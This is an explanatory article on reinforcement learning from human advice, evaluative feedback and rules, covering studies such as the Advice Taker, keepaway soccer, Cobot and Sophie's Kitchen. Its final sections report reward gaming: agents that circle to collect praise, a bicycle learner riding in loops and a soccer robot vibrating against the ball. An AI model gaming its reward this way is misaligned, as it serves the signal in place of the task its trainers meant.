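# Reinforcement learning from human advice, corrections and explanations

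## Learning from reward, and what a human teacher can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number. Nobody shows the agent the right answer, so it tries actions and, over many attempts, comes to favour those that brought higher numbers. The method suits problems where judging a result is easier than spelling out the steps, such as playing a video game or walking a robot across a room, but it is slow. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that an agent may need millions of training samples to learn to play one video game well.

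People learn faster than agents that learn from reward alone, partly because other people tell them things. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) trace the idea of teaching machines this way to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that machines might be taught much as children are. Starting in the 1990s, researchers built agents that could learn from a person's rules, approval and disapproval, demonstrations, corrections and explanations. How much this helps depends on what the person conveys and which part of the learning algorithm receives it.

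### States, actions and values

At each step the agent is in a *state*, a description of its situation that should contain everything it needs to choose an *action*. After the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that may be zero for long stretches. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, which can either always pick the same action in a given state or be probabilistic, taking action a in state s with probability π(a | s).

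The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, which may require passing up a reward now. Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with γ at zero maximizes only the next reward, and that it gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches one.

The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average value of the actions the policy would choose in that state. Suppose four actions are worth 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the policy picks among them at random, the average is 0.25, so the good action has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. Once the policy always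 picks the good action, the average is 1 and that action's advantage is zero, although its value has not changed. COACH, a later method, treats a trainer's feedback as an advantage because advantages change with the policy in this way.

Two difficulties recur throughout the subject. The first is *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions led to a reward that arrives at the end of a long run. The second is *exploration*, in which the agent must keep trying actions whose value it does not know, giving up reward it could have had from familiar ones.

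Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and "max" picks the highest value among the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the difference between an estimate based on this step and the agent's old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old estimate. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one.

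Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters w, for instance the weights of a neural network. REINFORCE, the textbook case, plays out a whole run, then goes back over it. For each step t it adds up the discounted reward that followed, G, and changes the parameters:

w ← w + α γᵗ G ∇ ln π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the chosen action more probable. A large positive G moves them far in that direction, and a negative G moves them in the opposite direction. Actor-critic methods learn a value function alongside the policy and use it to estimate the advantage, which replaces G.

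### What people can tell a learner

Researchers have used the word "advice" for nearly everything a person might give an agent, and Najar and Chetouani think this makes results harder to compare. They define advice broadly, as any teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without performing the task, so praise and correction both count. Distinguishing the kinds of advice is useful, and a driving lesson has examples of each.

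Advice, in the narrow sense, states what to do or avoid under given conditions, such as "If the light is amber and you can stop, stop." Evaluative feedback, such as "That was bad," judges recent behaviour without naming anything better. In a demonstration, the instructor drives the route while the pupil watches. An example of a correction is "You should have braked." An intervention is a correction in which the human takes control, for example by grabbing the wheel. An example of an explanation is "There was a cyclist in your blind spot."

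Evaluative feedback is the least demanding kind to give. It may be a number between −1 and 1 or a plain yes or no, and experimenters have collected it through buttons, speech, gestures and recordings of brain activity. Zhang and colleagues point out that the trainer has to judge the task accurately but need not be able to do it. But each signal carries little information. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) count a yes-or-no judgement as one bit and the naming of one action out of n as log₂ n bits, or three bits when there are eight actions. However, the trainer has to know the right action to name it.

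Najar and Chetouani arrange the inputs along an exploration-control spectrum. At one end, the agent learns alone from a fixed reward function. With evaluative feedback, it still has to try actions until one is approved, but then it can stop searching. With a correction, it doesn't have to find the right action by itself. Guidance, as they use the term, narrows the options to a few before the agent acts, and an instruction narrows them to one. Demonstration is at the other end because the person also controls the execution of the action, whereas an agent given an instruction may still do something else.

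The burden on the teacher rises in roughly the same direction, though unevenly. A written rule takes little time but requires someone who understands the task and knows what the agent's sensors can detect. A demonstration requires unbroken attention from start to finish. Explanations have no position of their own on the spectrum. A reason can identify the features of the situation that mattered without specifying an action, and so affect how far a lesson carries over to other states. Zhang and colleagues describe one form of explanation, an attention map that the trainer provides alongside the state.

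### Where the input enters

An agent turns rewards into values, values into a policy, and the policy into a decision. Najar and Chetouani sort methods that use human input by whether that input changes the rewards, the values, the policy or the decision.

At the reward stage, the agent adds the human signal H to the reward from the environment, R′ = R + βH, where β is a weight that usually shrinks during training. The learning rule then treats both signals alike, so approval given three steps later raises the value of the current action through the max term in the Q-learning update.

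At the value stage, the teacher's input changes Q directly. A rule such as "under this condition, prefer action a" can add a constant to the value of a whenever the condition holds.

At the policy stage, human feedback changes the action probabilities. It can replace the return G in the policy-gradient update, or the agent can multiply its own action probabilities by those it infers from the teacher's signals.

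At the last stage, where the agent makes a single decision, the teacher picks or restricts the next action without changing the agent's values or policy. The agent learns only from what happens after that action.

H may be the raw signal or, as in TAMER, a prediction from a model of the teacher that the agent has trained on earlier signals. A model still works when the teacher stops giving signals. The robot system in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* uses both. An action the person suggests can change the robot's next move, and it also trains a model of what the person would suggest or approve.

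The choice of stage matters because Q values and human feedback carry different information. Because of discounting, a Q value reflects how far away the goal is. A "yes" to one action doesn't, and Najar and Chetouani argue that using it to modify rewards or values can therefore mislead the agent. They conclude that methods acting on the policy have performed better overall, though the comparisons they cite for this all concern evaluative feedback.

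### Ten junctions

Suppose an agent must pass ten junctions, each with four exits, only one of which is correct. A wrong exit ends the run, and the agent receives a reward only after choosing correctly at all ten junctions.

An agent that chooses at random gets through with probability (1/4)¹⁰, so it needs 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 runs on average to get its first reward. If the Q-learning table starts at zero, updates change nothing until then, because every reward and every next value is zero. The first reward changes only the entry for the last junction. Value then spreads back one junction at a time, and for each step back the agent must again choose correctly by chance at every junction that still has no value. This takes about another 350,000 runs, even if the agent always takes an exit of known value when it has one.

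With a perfect teacher who says yes or no after each choice, the agent can try the exits at each junction in random order and drop those the teacher rejects. The right exit is equally likely to come up after zero, one, two or three rejections, so the average is 1.5 rejections per junction, or 15 for all ten. If the teacher instead names the right exit after each mistake, the ten junctions take an average of 7.5 corrections, because the agent's first guess is wrong three times in four. If the teacher knows that the right exit is always the one under a green lamp, telling the agent that single rule is enough.

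| Teacher's help | Runs, up to and including the first reward | Choices the agent makes | Signals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 | about 1.4 million | 0 |
| Rejects wrong exits | 16 | 92.5 | 15 |
| Names the right exit after a mistake | 8.5 | about 51 | 7.5 |
| States one rule | 1 | 10 | 1 |

All the figures are averages, and "signals needed" counts silence as approval.

Whitehead (1991) proved results of this kind for a class of idealised tasks in which the agent can undo every action. A Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero wanders at random until it first reaches the goal. If a random move is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the task (the largest distance from the goal). Even at odds of 51 to 49 against, the search time climbs quickly with depth, and at 55 to 45 the steep climb starts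 almost immediately. Whitehead considered unfavourable odds normal for interesting problems. For example, a robot that fits engine parts together at random will mostly do useless or harmful things.

He found that when a critic approves or rejects actions, the search time is at most linear in the number of states, even if the critic comments only occasionally. If the agent can also undo a rejected action or start over, the expected time depends on the length of the solution, not on the number of states.

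These gains rest on assumptions that real teaching rarely meets, including that the teacher makes no errors. If she is right about each junction 95% of the time, she is right about all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In the remaining cases, an agent that treats her word as final never reaches the reward. Whitehead therefore limited his method to skilled and attentive critics, although it tolerated some noise and some missing feedback in his simulations.

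The feedback here also arrives without delay. If a person reacts one choice late, her "no" to a wrong exit at junction five arrives after the agent has returned to the start and chosen at junction one, so the agent applies the disapproval to the entry for that later choice. This is the credit assignment problem again, with feedback instead of reward.

The table of states is also small, with only forty entries, and the agent soon returns to most of those states. A video-game screen hardly ever recurs exactly, so an agent learning a video game has to apply each judgement to similar screens. One judgement can then guide the agent on many screens, but it will mislead the agent on any that call for a different action.

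Finally, the teacher has to watch constantly. She follows 92.5 choices to make 15 useful rejections, which is bearable, but following millions would not be. Bignold and colleagues cite research in which people grew frustrated and bored when a learning program kept asking them questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that live rewards delay learning, because the program has to wait for the human. The methods the survey covers gather feedback indirectly and on a separate schedule.

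### Three things to measure

Claims of "faster learning" are clearer when they report two measures separately. *Sample efficiency* is how little experience in the environment the agent needs, counted in the example as runs or choices. *Teacher effort* is the human time and the number of signals. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Counting only signals understates the effort if someone had to watch throughout, or study the task for a week before finding the rule about the green lamp.

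*Controllability* is how far a person can decide, and later change, which behaviour the agent learns. Suppose two exits at the fourth junction now lead onward, and the teacher wants the agent to use the new one because people are standing behind the old one. With a rule-based learner, she adds one exception. With yes-or-no feedback, she has to watch for the agent to reach that junction and reject the old exit each time until it settles on the new one.

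Whether either change lasts depends on where it enters the learning process. If the weight β shrinks to zero, the human signal fades out and the agent ends up with whatever behaviour the task's own reward favours, so the teacher has sped up learning without changing its result. A suggestion for a single decision is limited in the same way, since the agent keeps the habit only if the reward supports it. When feedback alters the policy and no other reward competes with it, the agent keeps what the teacher taught it, including her mistakes.

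## Advice written as rules

In the junction example, a teacher who knew about the green lamp could convey in one sentence what otherwise took 15 rejections. The idea of a program that people could teach in this way is older than reinforcement learning. In the late 1950s, John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* described one called the Advice Taker. It would hold its knowledge as sentences in formal logic, draw conclusions from them and act whenever a conclusion was an instruction. A person could improve its behaviour just by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how the program worked.

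McCarthy thought that a program had to be capable of being told an idea before it could be expected to learn that idea by itself. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could adjust the weight it gave to features of a position but could not discover an abstract strategic principle such as the opposition. He also saw a difficulty with neural networks, because a change in behaviour that can be described briefly in words may not correspond to any simple change in the network's weights.

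### Making advice usable

In 1981, Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow divided advice-taking into five steps. The program receives the advice, translates it into an internal representation, converts that into a form it can use, integrates the result with what it already has, and judges whether the advice was good. The teaching notes *Automated Advice Taking* add that integration can introduce redundancy and contradictions.

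The conversion step turned out to be hard, as the card game Hearts shows. Players try not to win tricks that contain penalty cards. Sensible advice is "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left", because that opponent can throw a penalty card on the trick. The advice is clear, but a program can't carry it out because the opponents' hands are hidden. *Operationalizing Heuristics* (Mostow and Hayes-Roth, 1979) defined the missing step as turning expressions that are well defined but not executable into ones that are. For the Hearts advice, a program might instead count how many cards of the suit have already appeared.

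Mostow's program BAR, which he described in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (1983), turned advice into procedures by applying a series of transformations. Different series turned the same advice into very different procedures. An earlier program, FOO, worked on the advice to avoid taking points. The notes in *Example Learning System* explain that a person first had to write this advice as a formal expression. FOO then replaced terms such as "avoid" and "trick" with their definitions until it had something it could use in play.

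Jones (1990), in *Brainstormer*, likened FOO to a compiler for a very high-level language and objected that people usually advise someone who is already stuck on a problem, whereas FOO built its player from scratch out of the advice. Other systems did take advice while solving a problem, but the adviser had to specify exactly where the program should use it, which meant knowing how the program worked internally.

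### Rules inside a neural network

In reinforcement learning, a person could advise an agent that was already playing, and the advice could be tested against the reward. *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) describes a system in which a person watches the agent play and occasionally writes a suggestion in a simple programming language. The agent is a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table. The network takes a description of the situation as input and outputs a value for each action.

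Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on the 1994 paper, reproduces two pieces of advice for a video game. One is an if-then rule with a two-step plan. If an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north, the agent should move east and then north, which leaves the obstacle directly to its west, on the enemy's side. The other is a loop. When the agent is surrounded, an enemy is near and there is something it can push east, it should keep pushing east and moving east until it can't push any more or is no longer surrounded.

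A compiler adds such advice to the network. It first connects words such as "near" and "west" to the agent's sensors. The agent divides the space around it into sectors, and each input gives the percentage of one sector filled by one type of object. The compiler then adds hidden units (the units between inputs and outputs) next to the existing ones, so the agent keeps what it has already learned.

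Take the first step of the plan as a rule of its own: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east. The numbers here are only illustrative. Let x₁ be the input for the enemy and x₂ the input for the obstacle, each between 0 and 1. The compiler gives the new hidden unit the output

h = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 15)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 5 and the unit's output is 0.993. If only one of them is 1, the sum is −5 and the output is 0.007. The unit therefore behaves almost exactly like the word "and". It also copes with partial evidence: if the enemy input is only 0.6, the output is 0.73.

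The compiler links this unit to the output for "move east" with a weight of 1. Suppose the network previously gave moving east a value of 0.4 and staying put a value of 0.9. When both conditions hold, the value of moving east becomes 0.4 + 0.993, or about 1.39, so the agent moves east. When only one holds, the value rises by 0.007 and the agent stays put.

Now suppose the advice is bad, and the Q-learning update after each move east gives a target of 0.2. The estimate is too high by 1.19. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update lowers the new weight from 1 to 0.88. If the target stays the same and no other weight changes, the value of moving east drops below 0.9 at the sixth update, and the agent goes back to staying put. In practice, training also adjusts the weights leading into the hidden unit, so the rule's conditions can change too. For example, the unit might come to respond only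 when the enemy is very close.

A two-step plan, such as moving east and then north, needs memory, because the agent should move north only if it has just moved east as part of the plan. The compiler adds a state unit that switches on with the first step. At the next time step, the network receives that unit's previous value and the agent's last action as extra inputs, and a second hidden unit uses them to raise the value of moving north. A loop uses two state units, one for each action in the cycle.

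For the test, Maclin and Shavlik used a simulated world in which the agent could move or push in four directions or do nothing. They trained agents for 1,000 episodes, added one of four pieces of advice and trained them for another 2,000. Agents without advice trained for all 3,000, so both groups had the same amount of experience. Nandivada gives these averages:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
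|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Total reward rose by between 30% and 52%, and all four gains were significant at the 99% level. The other columns show that a person could, to some extent, choose what to improve by choosing the advice. Agents given the advice on eliminating enemies captured almost three times as many enemies as agents without advice, and more than any other group. Agents given the advice on being surrounded survived longest.

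In a second experiment, Maclin and Shavlik gave the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000. The agents eventually earned about the same reward regardless of when they got the advice. A teacher can therefore wait to see what the agent gets wrong before deciding what to write.

Nandivada criticised the system for accepting only one piece of advice at a time. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, reported that further advice later in training could raise the reward again. They also found their method more powerful than a naive technique for using advice.

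A National Science Foundation grant to the University of Wisconsin supported this kind of work from 1996 to 2002. Its stated aim was to widen the "information pipeline" between humans and machine learners, who until then had communicated mostly through labelled examples. The adviser would not have to understand the learner's internal representations, and the advice could be incomplete or partly wrong. But the adviser still had to write a small program, using terms that someone had already connected to the sensors.

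### Rules as constraints on values

Once a rule is built into a network, training changes its weights along with all the others, and the agent no longer has a separate copy of the original advice. A later method, knowledge-based kernel regression, keeps advice separate from experience and weighs the two against each other each time the agent learns. Mangasarian and colleagues designed it for ordinary prediction problems, and Maclin, Shavlik and others adapted it to reinforcement learning.

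Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, describe a version for simulated soccer. The agent estimates each action's value as a weighted sum of features, mostly distances and angles between players. After every 25 games it works out the weights afresh, choosing the ones that make this total as small as possible:

ModelSize + C × DataMisfit + μ × AdviceMisfit

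ModelSize is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the agent favours simple formulas. DataMisfit is the total gap between the agent's estimates and the values derived from its games. AdviceMisfit measures how far the estimates fall short of what the advice requires. C and μ set how much each misfit counts.

In the method's original form, a rule required an action to have a high value under certain conditions. That is awkward for a person, who may be sure that shooting beats passing without having any idea what number either should have. The later form states a preference between two actions instead:

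Bx ≤ d ⟹ Q_p(x) − Q_n(x) ≥ β

Here x is the list of features, and Bx ≤ d expresses the conditions, such as "feature 5 is at most 10". When these conditions hold, the preferred action p should be worth at least β more than the action n. The adviser can recommend a single action by stating that it is preferable to each of the others.

Experience can overrule a preference given as advice. Suppose that in one situation the agent's games give estimated values of 0.5 for passing and 0.3 for shooting, but the advice requires shooting to be worth 0.1 more than passing. To satisfy the advice, the estimate for shooting would have to rise by 0.3. If the agent has n examples of shooting there, and many more of passing, raising the estimate adds a penalty of n × C × 0.3 for misfitting the data, while leaving it alone adds a penalty of μ × 0.3 for misfitting the advice. If model size is ignored, the agent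 follows the advice as long as μ is greater than nC. If μ is ten times C, for example, the agent stops following the advice at the eleventh example of shooting. Torrey and colleagues also reduce μ over time, so the advice counts for less as the agent gains experience.

An earlier experiment by Torrey, Walker and colleagues, in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning* (2008), tested one such rule in a game called BreakAway. Three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper, and are rewarded only for a goal. Attackers that act at random score about 1% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, they reach about 50% after around 2,000 games. The rule was that the attacker with the ball should shoot at a part of the goal if that part was less than 10 metres away and the angle between it and the goalkeeper was more than 40 degrees.

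Agents with this rule scored significantly more often until about 1,750 games, after which the two groups levelled off at a similar scoring rate. The rule took very little time to write and improved sample efficiency, but not final performance.

The same method accepts rules that no person wrote. Torrey and colleagues had a program extract rules from agents trained on other soccer games and passed them to BreakAway agents as advice. The advice gave the BreakAway agents an advantage that lasted until they had played 1,500, 1,750 or 2,750 games, depending on the source game. A person still had to specify which players in one game corresponded to which in the other. For the two source games that involved no shooting, the researchers supplied the advice about shooting themselves.

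### A fixed bonus in robot soccer

There are simpler ways to build a rule into a value-based learner. One is to turn the rule into extra reward, using a potential-based formula that leaves the best policy unchanged. Another is to add a constant to the value of the action the rule recommends, as Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues did in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004).

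Their test was keepaway, in which three "keepers" try to keep a ball from two "takers" in a 20-by-20-metre square. The keepers earn a constant reward for every time step they keep the ball. The keeper with the ball either holds it or passes to one of its two teammates, and ready-made skills handle the running and kicking. The keeper chooses by estimating, from 13 distances and angles, how long the team will keep the ball after each option.

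The researchers added an *advice unit* alongside this estimate. When a rule's conditions hold, the unit adds 2.0 to the value of an action the rule favours, or subtracts 2.0 from one it warns against. These amounts are fixed, but the learned part of the estimate can shift to cancel them, so the agent can still unlearn bad advice. The unit uses the full state of the game, so a rule can refer to things the learner's 13 variables leave out.

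The four pieces of advice were initial ideas from watching the keepers train, and nobody tuned them. For each one, Kuhlmann and colleagues compared five training runs that used it with five that used no advice.

| Advice | What the keeper should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keep the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres | Consistently better play, but no faster learning |
| Quadrant | Pass to a teammate in another quarter of the field if no opponent is there | Better play, but no faster learning |
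| Lane | Pass to a teammate if no opponent is in the triangle between them | Better play, by a smaller margin |
| Edge | Don't pass to a teammate in the same 5-metre strip along the edge | No consistent benefit, though one run seemed to gain |

The hold advice was a response to keepers passing too often early in training, so one would expect it to help most then. Instead, it raised performance without speeding up learning, which surprised Kuhlmann and colleagues. In BreakAway, by contrast, the rule helped early and made no difference later. This difference may be partly due to how the advice was weighted, since its weight shrank during training in BreakAway but the bonus stayed throughout in keepaway. It is less likely that the advice helped by giving the learner extra information, at least for the hold advice, because the distance to the nearest taker was already one of the learner's variables.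 The experiment had five runs per condition in one game, so it can't settle the matter, and Kuhlmann and colleagues described it as preliminary.

Kuhlmann and colleagues also tried giving the keepers two or more rules at once. The keepers still did better than with no advice, but typically not as well as with a single rule. They suggested that the rules were cancelling each other out. For example, when no opponent is within 8 metres and the lane to a teammate is open, the hold rule adds 2.0 to holding and the lane rule adds 2.0 to passing, so the difference between the two is unchanged. Other work, including Maclin's 1995 doctoral thesis, had found that the benefits of several pieces of advice add up.

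The long-term aim was to let people give this advice in ordinary English. The experiments used rules written in CLang, a formal language from a RoboCup competition in which teams write instructions for simulated players. The hold rule in CLang defines a circle with a radius of 8 metres around the player, requires that it contain no opponents, and names the hold action.

To translate English into CLang, the researchers collected 500 statements from the 2003 competition and wrote an English version of each. They trained a program to find rules for rewriting phrases. One rule turns "player N has the ball" into the matching CLang condition, another turns "pass to player N" into an action, and others join the pieces together. In tests on sentences it had not seen, the program got about a third completely right and most of the rest mostly right. A mostly right translation may not be good enough,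 because one wrong player number produces a valid instruction that the teacher never gave. So in 2004 a teacher would still have had to check the CLang.

### Advice without exact conditions

People often leave out the conditions when they give advice, so even a perfect translator would not have solved the whole problem. Someone teaching the video game *Super Mario Bros.* will say that Mario should jump on enemies, but not how far away the enemy should be or how fast Mario should be moving, both of which a conventional rule needs. In *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016) let the agent learn those details itself.

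One method ties an action to a type of object. The agent learns separate values for each type, so "jump" can apply to enemies without affecting coins. It first follows the advice a set number of times wherever the object appears, then relies on what it has learned. In one case, the advice was to jump right on meeting a Goomba, a common enemy in the Mario games. The agent learned that this worked when the Goomba was to Mario's right, neither too close nor too far, and was a bad idea when the Goomba was above him.

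Participants in an experiment gave the advice, each naming one action for every object. After 400 trials, agents given the best participant's advice fell into chasms about 16% of the time, compared with 34% for agents given none. Agents given deliberately bad advice also fell 34% of the time, so they had recovered from it by then. A typical participant's advice may have helped less than the best.

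Krening and colleagues also let people say what *not* to do. A warning about one object matters even when the agent is dealing with another, so the agent adds up each action's values across all the objects before choosing. Including warnings roughly doubled the reward the agent earned for different objects. Since a few sentences cover the whole game, the teacher has little need to limit them, unlike a teacher who advises on single moves and has to decide when to give each piece of advice.

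### Advice about what should happen over time

Some instructions specify an order of events, such as "get the key, then go to the door". Maclin and Shavlik's state units could handle a sequence of actions, but here the agent may need many different actions to complete each part. *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues) used linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The instruction becomes "eventually the agent is at the key, and after that it is eventually at the door". "Avoid the nails" becomes "always, the agent is not at a nail".

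A program converts each formula into an automaton, which tracks the agent's progress through a set of stages with conditions for moving between them. The key-and-door formula has three stages: before the key, after the key, and after the door. The advice to avoid nails stays in force even after the agent steps on one.

An agent can't use the advice "get the key" if it doesn't know which moves lead to keys. The researchers therefore gave the agent a rough estimate of how many steps away each object was, ignoring walls. If a key is three squares to the right, the estimate is 2 after a step right and 4 after a step left.

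The agent explores by heading for actions it has not yet tried, and builds a model of what each one does. Advice only changes the order in which it tries them. The agent first tries actions that seem to bring the next stage closer, and puts off any that would break a prohibition. It keeps exploring until it has tried every action within reach, so if each action always has the same result in a given state, it ends up with the best policy, however bad the advice was.

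Toro Icarte and colleagues tested advice written as rules on ten random maps, each with four rooms. An agent that fell into a hole lost 1,000 points and the run ended. In 50,000 training steps, the agent without advice never reached the last door. Neither did the agent advised to collect keys and go to doors, because it always fell into a hole first. Advice to avoid holes and nails produced better results, and the agent did best when it had this together with other advice, perhaps because one rule gave it a destination and the other ruled out certain ways of getting there.

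On a simpler map without holes, the agent with detailed advice about the key and door soon learned a good policy, but the agent without advice was quicker to find the best one because it explored nearby squares instead of heading for the key. An agent told to visit every nail learned to do that first, and found the best policy only slowly.

The influence of good advice fades in the same way, because the reward alone determines what the agent ends up doing. A teacher who wants the agent to always avoid the nails, even where crossing one would earn more reward, has to change the reward or forbid the action.

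### Reading the manual

All these methods need a person to write something for the agent, but Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2011) used a text written for human players, the official manual of the strategy game *Civilization II*. In each situation the agent chose the sentence that seemed most relevant and used its words, along with the state of the game, to estimate the value of its actions. Nobody had marked which sentences applied to which situations, so the agent learned to choose sentences, as well as to play, from how well it did in simulated play. It won more games against the built-in opponent than a version without the text.

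Using an existing manual takes almost no teacher effort, but it gives the teacher less control than writing a single rule would, because the agent decides which sentences to use and how to interpret them.

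## Adding human approval to the reward

A person who can't state a rule may still recognise good behaviour. The simplest way to use her judgement is to give her one button for approval and another for disapproval, and to add each press to the task's reward as a signal H. If the task has no reward of its own, the agent learns from H alone.

Early experiments showed that ordinary users don't give approval the way an environment gives reward. This design assumes that they give it consistently, without tiring, and only for what has just happened.

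### Cobot

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program that joined LambdaMOO, an online world where users talk and act by typing text. Cobot spent most of its time in a public chat room. From May 2000, it chose one of nine actions every few minutes: stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which users sign up to a statement.

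Users could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. It also counted gestures that users already exchanged in play, such as hugs and spankings, as weaker signals. Cobot applied all feedback to the last action its learning algorithm had chosen. This caused some errors because Cobot also answered questions using older functions that did not learn. A user who praised an answer was instead rewarding an unrelated action from a few minutes before.

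Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies of the users in the room. Isbell and colleagues expected a few people to do most of the training and didn't want them to dictate Cobot's behaviour towards everyone else. In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions. As expected, most came from a few people. Of the 254 users who gave any, 218 gave 20 or fewer.

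For most users, Cobot learned a policy that was close to random. It learned more from people who had strong preferences and made the effort to train it. One user gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for that user chose them with probability 0.99. Another gave feedback 69 times and preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for that user chose these comments with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. When either user was in the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what that user liked.

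Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues suggest instead that users grew bored with things they had once enjoyed, and that users whose tastes Cobot had learned no longer felt any need to reward it. Both of the dedicated trainers gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot was doing what they wanted. The experiment had no control group and nobody could repeat it, so the evidence for this account comes largely from those two people. Still, an agent that counts silence as zero reward can't distinguish a satisfied user from an indifferent one.

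### The virtual kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) studied the trainers more closely. They built a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot learns to bake a cake. It has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has about 10,000 states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave a reward of −1 and sent the robot back to the start. The robot used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75.

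Eighteen people trained the robot. They could send any reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down, but they couldn't tell it what to do. They could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, although the algorithm treated these rewards like any others. They could train for as long as they liked, and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake the robot could then bake alone. All but one succeeded in teaching the task.

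The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many participants used them to guide the robot's next action. Eight of the 18 gave most of their object rewards to something other than the object the robot had last used. The clearest case was praise for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while the robot was facing it. The recipe never calls for leaving either one there, so the praise could only mean "use this next". Fifteen people gave such praise at least once. But the algorithm credited every reward to what the robot had already done. If the robot had just put down the flour, praise meant to draw it to the bowl rewarded it for putting down the flour.

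Participants also praised more than they criticised, with positive rewards making up 69.8% of the total on average. Thomaz and colleagues first thought this was because the robot improved, but most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have stopped criticising because it seemed to have no effect. When criticised, a Q-learning agent changes a number in its table and carries on, so it appears to ignore the trainer.

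Unlike Cobot's users, the kitchen participants gave more feedback as training went on, and by the third quarter many were giving about one reward per action. Thomaz and colleagues had expected a decline, and they attribute the increase to people realising that their feedback was working. The settings also differed. The kitchen participants trained for a single session and were paid for results, while Cobot's users came and went for months.

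In follow-up studies, Thomaz and Breazeal changed the game to match what people had been trying to do. They added a separate guidance signal that let a trainer point the robot to an object before it acted, and the robot then chose among actions involving that object. Najar and Chetouani classify this as biasing the decision, because it doesn't change the reward. With guidance, the robot learned the task in fewer trials and made fewer failed attempts. When trainers had a separate button for encouragement, they sent less encouragement through the reward signal. The researchers also had the robot undo its last action, where possible, after criticism, which gave the trainer a visible response and made learning more efficient. These results suggest that much of the trouble came from using a single reward signal for several kinds of message.

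### How praise creates loops

The bias towards praise does more harm than noise would, because an agent that adds up future rewards may get more reward by repeating a praised step than by finishing the task.

Suppose an agent is one step from the finish. Finishing earns a task reward of 4 and ends the run. The agent can also step back, which the trainer ignores, and then step forward again, which she praises with a reward of 1. If it keeps going back and forth, it collects 1 on every second step. The first praise comes one step from now, so the total value of circling forever is

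γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Value of finishing now | Value of circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 49.7 |
| 1 | 4 | unlimited |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent never finishes. It has learned correctly from the rewards it received, but those rewards don't match the task the trainer had in mind. She could prevent this by criticising every step back as strongly as she praises every step forward, since the agent would then lose slightly more reward than it gained on each lap. People who give more than twice as much praise as criticism are unlikely to do this.

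Reward designers had met the same problem without a human trainer. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes two cases. In one, a learner on a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it rode in small circles near the start. In the other, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stayed beside it and vibrated, touching it as often as it could.

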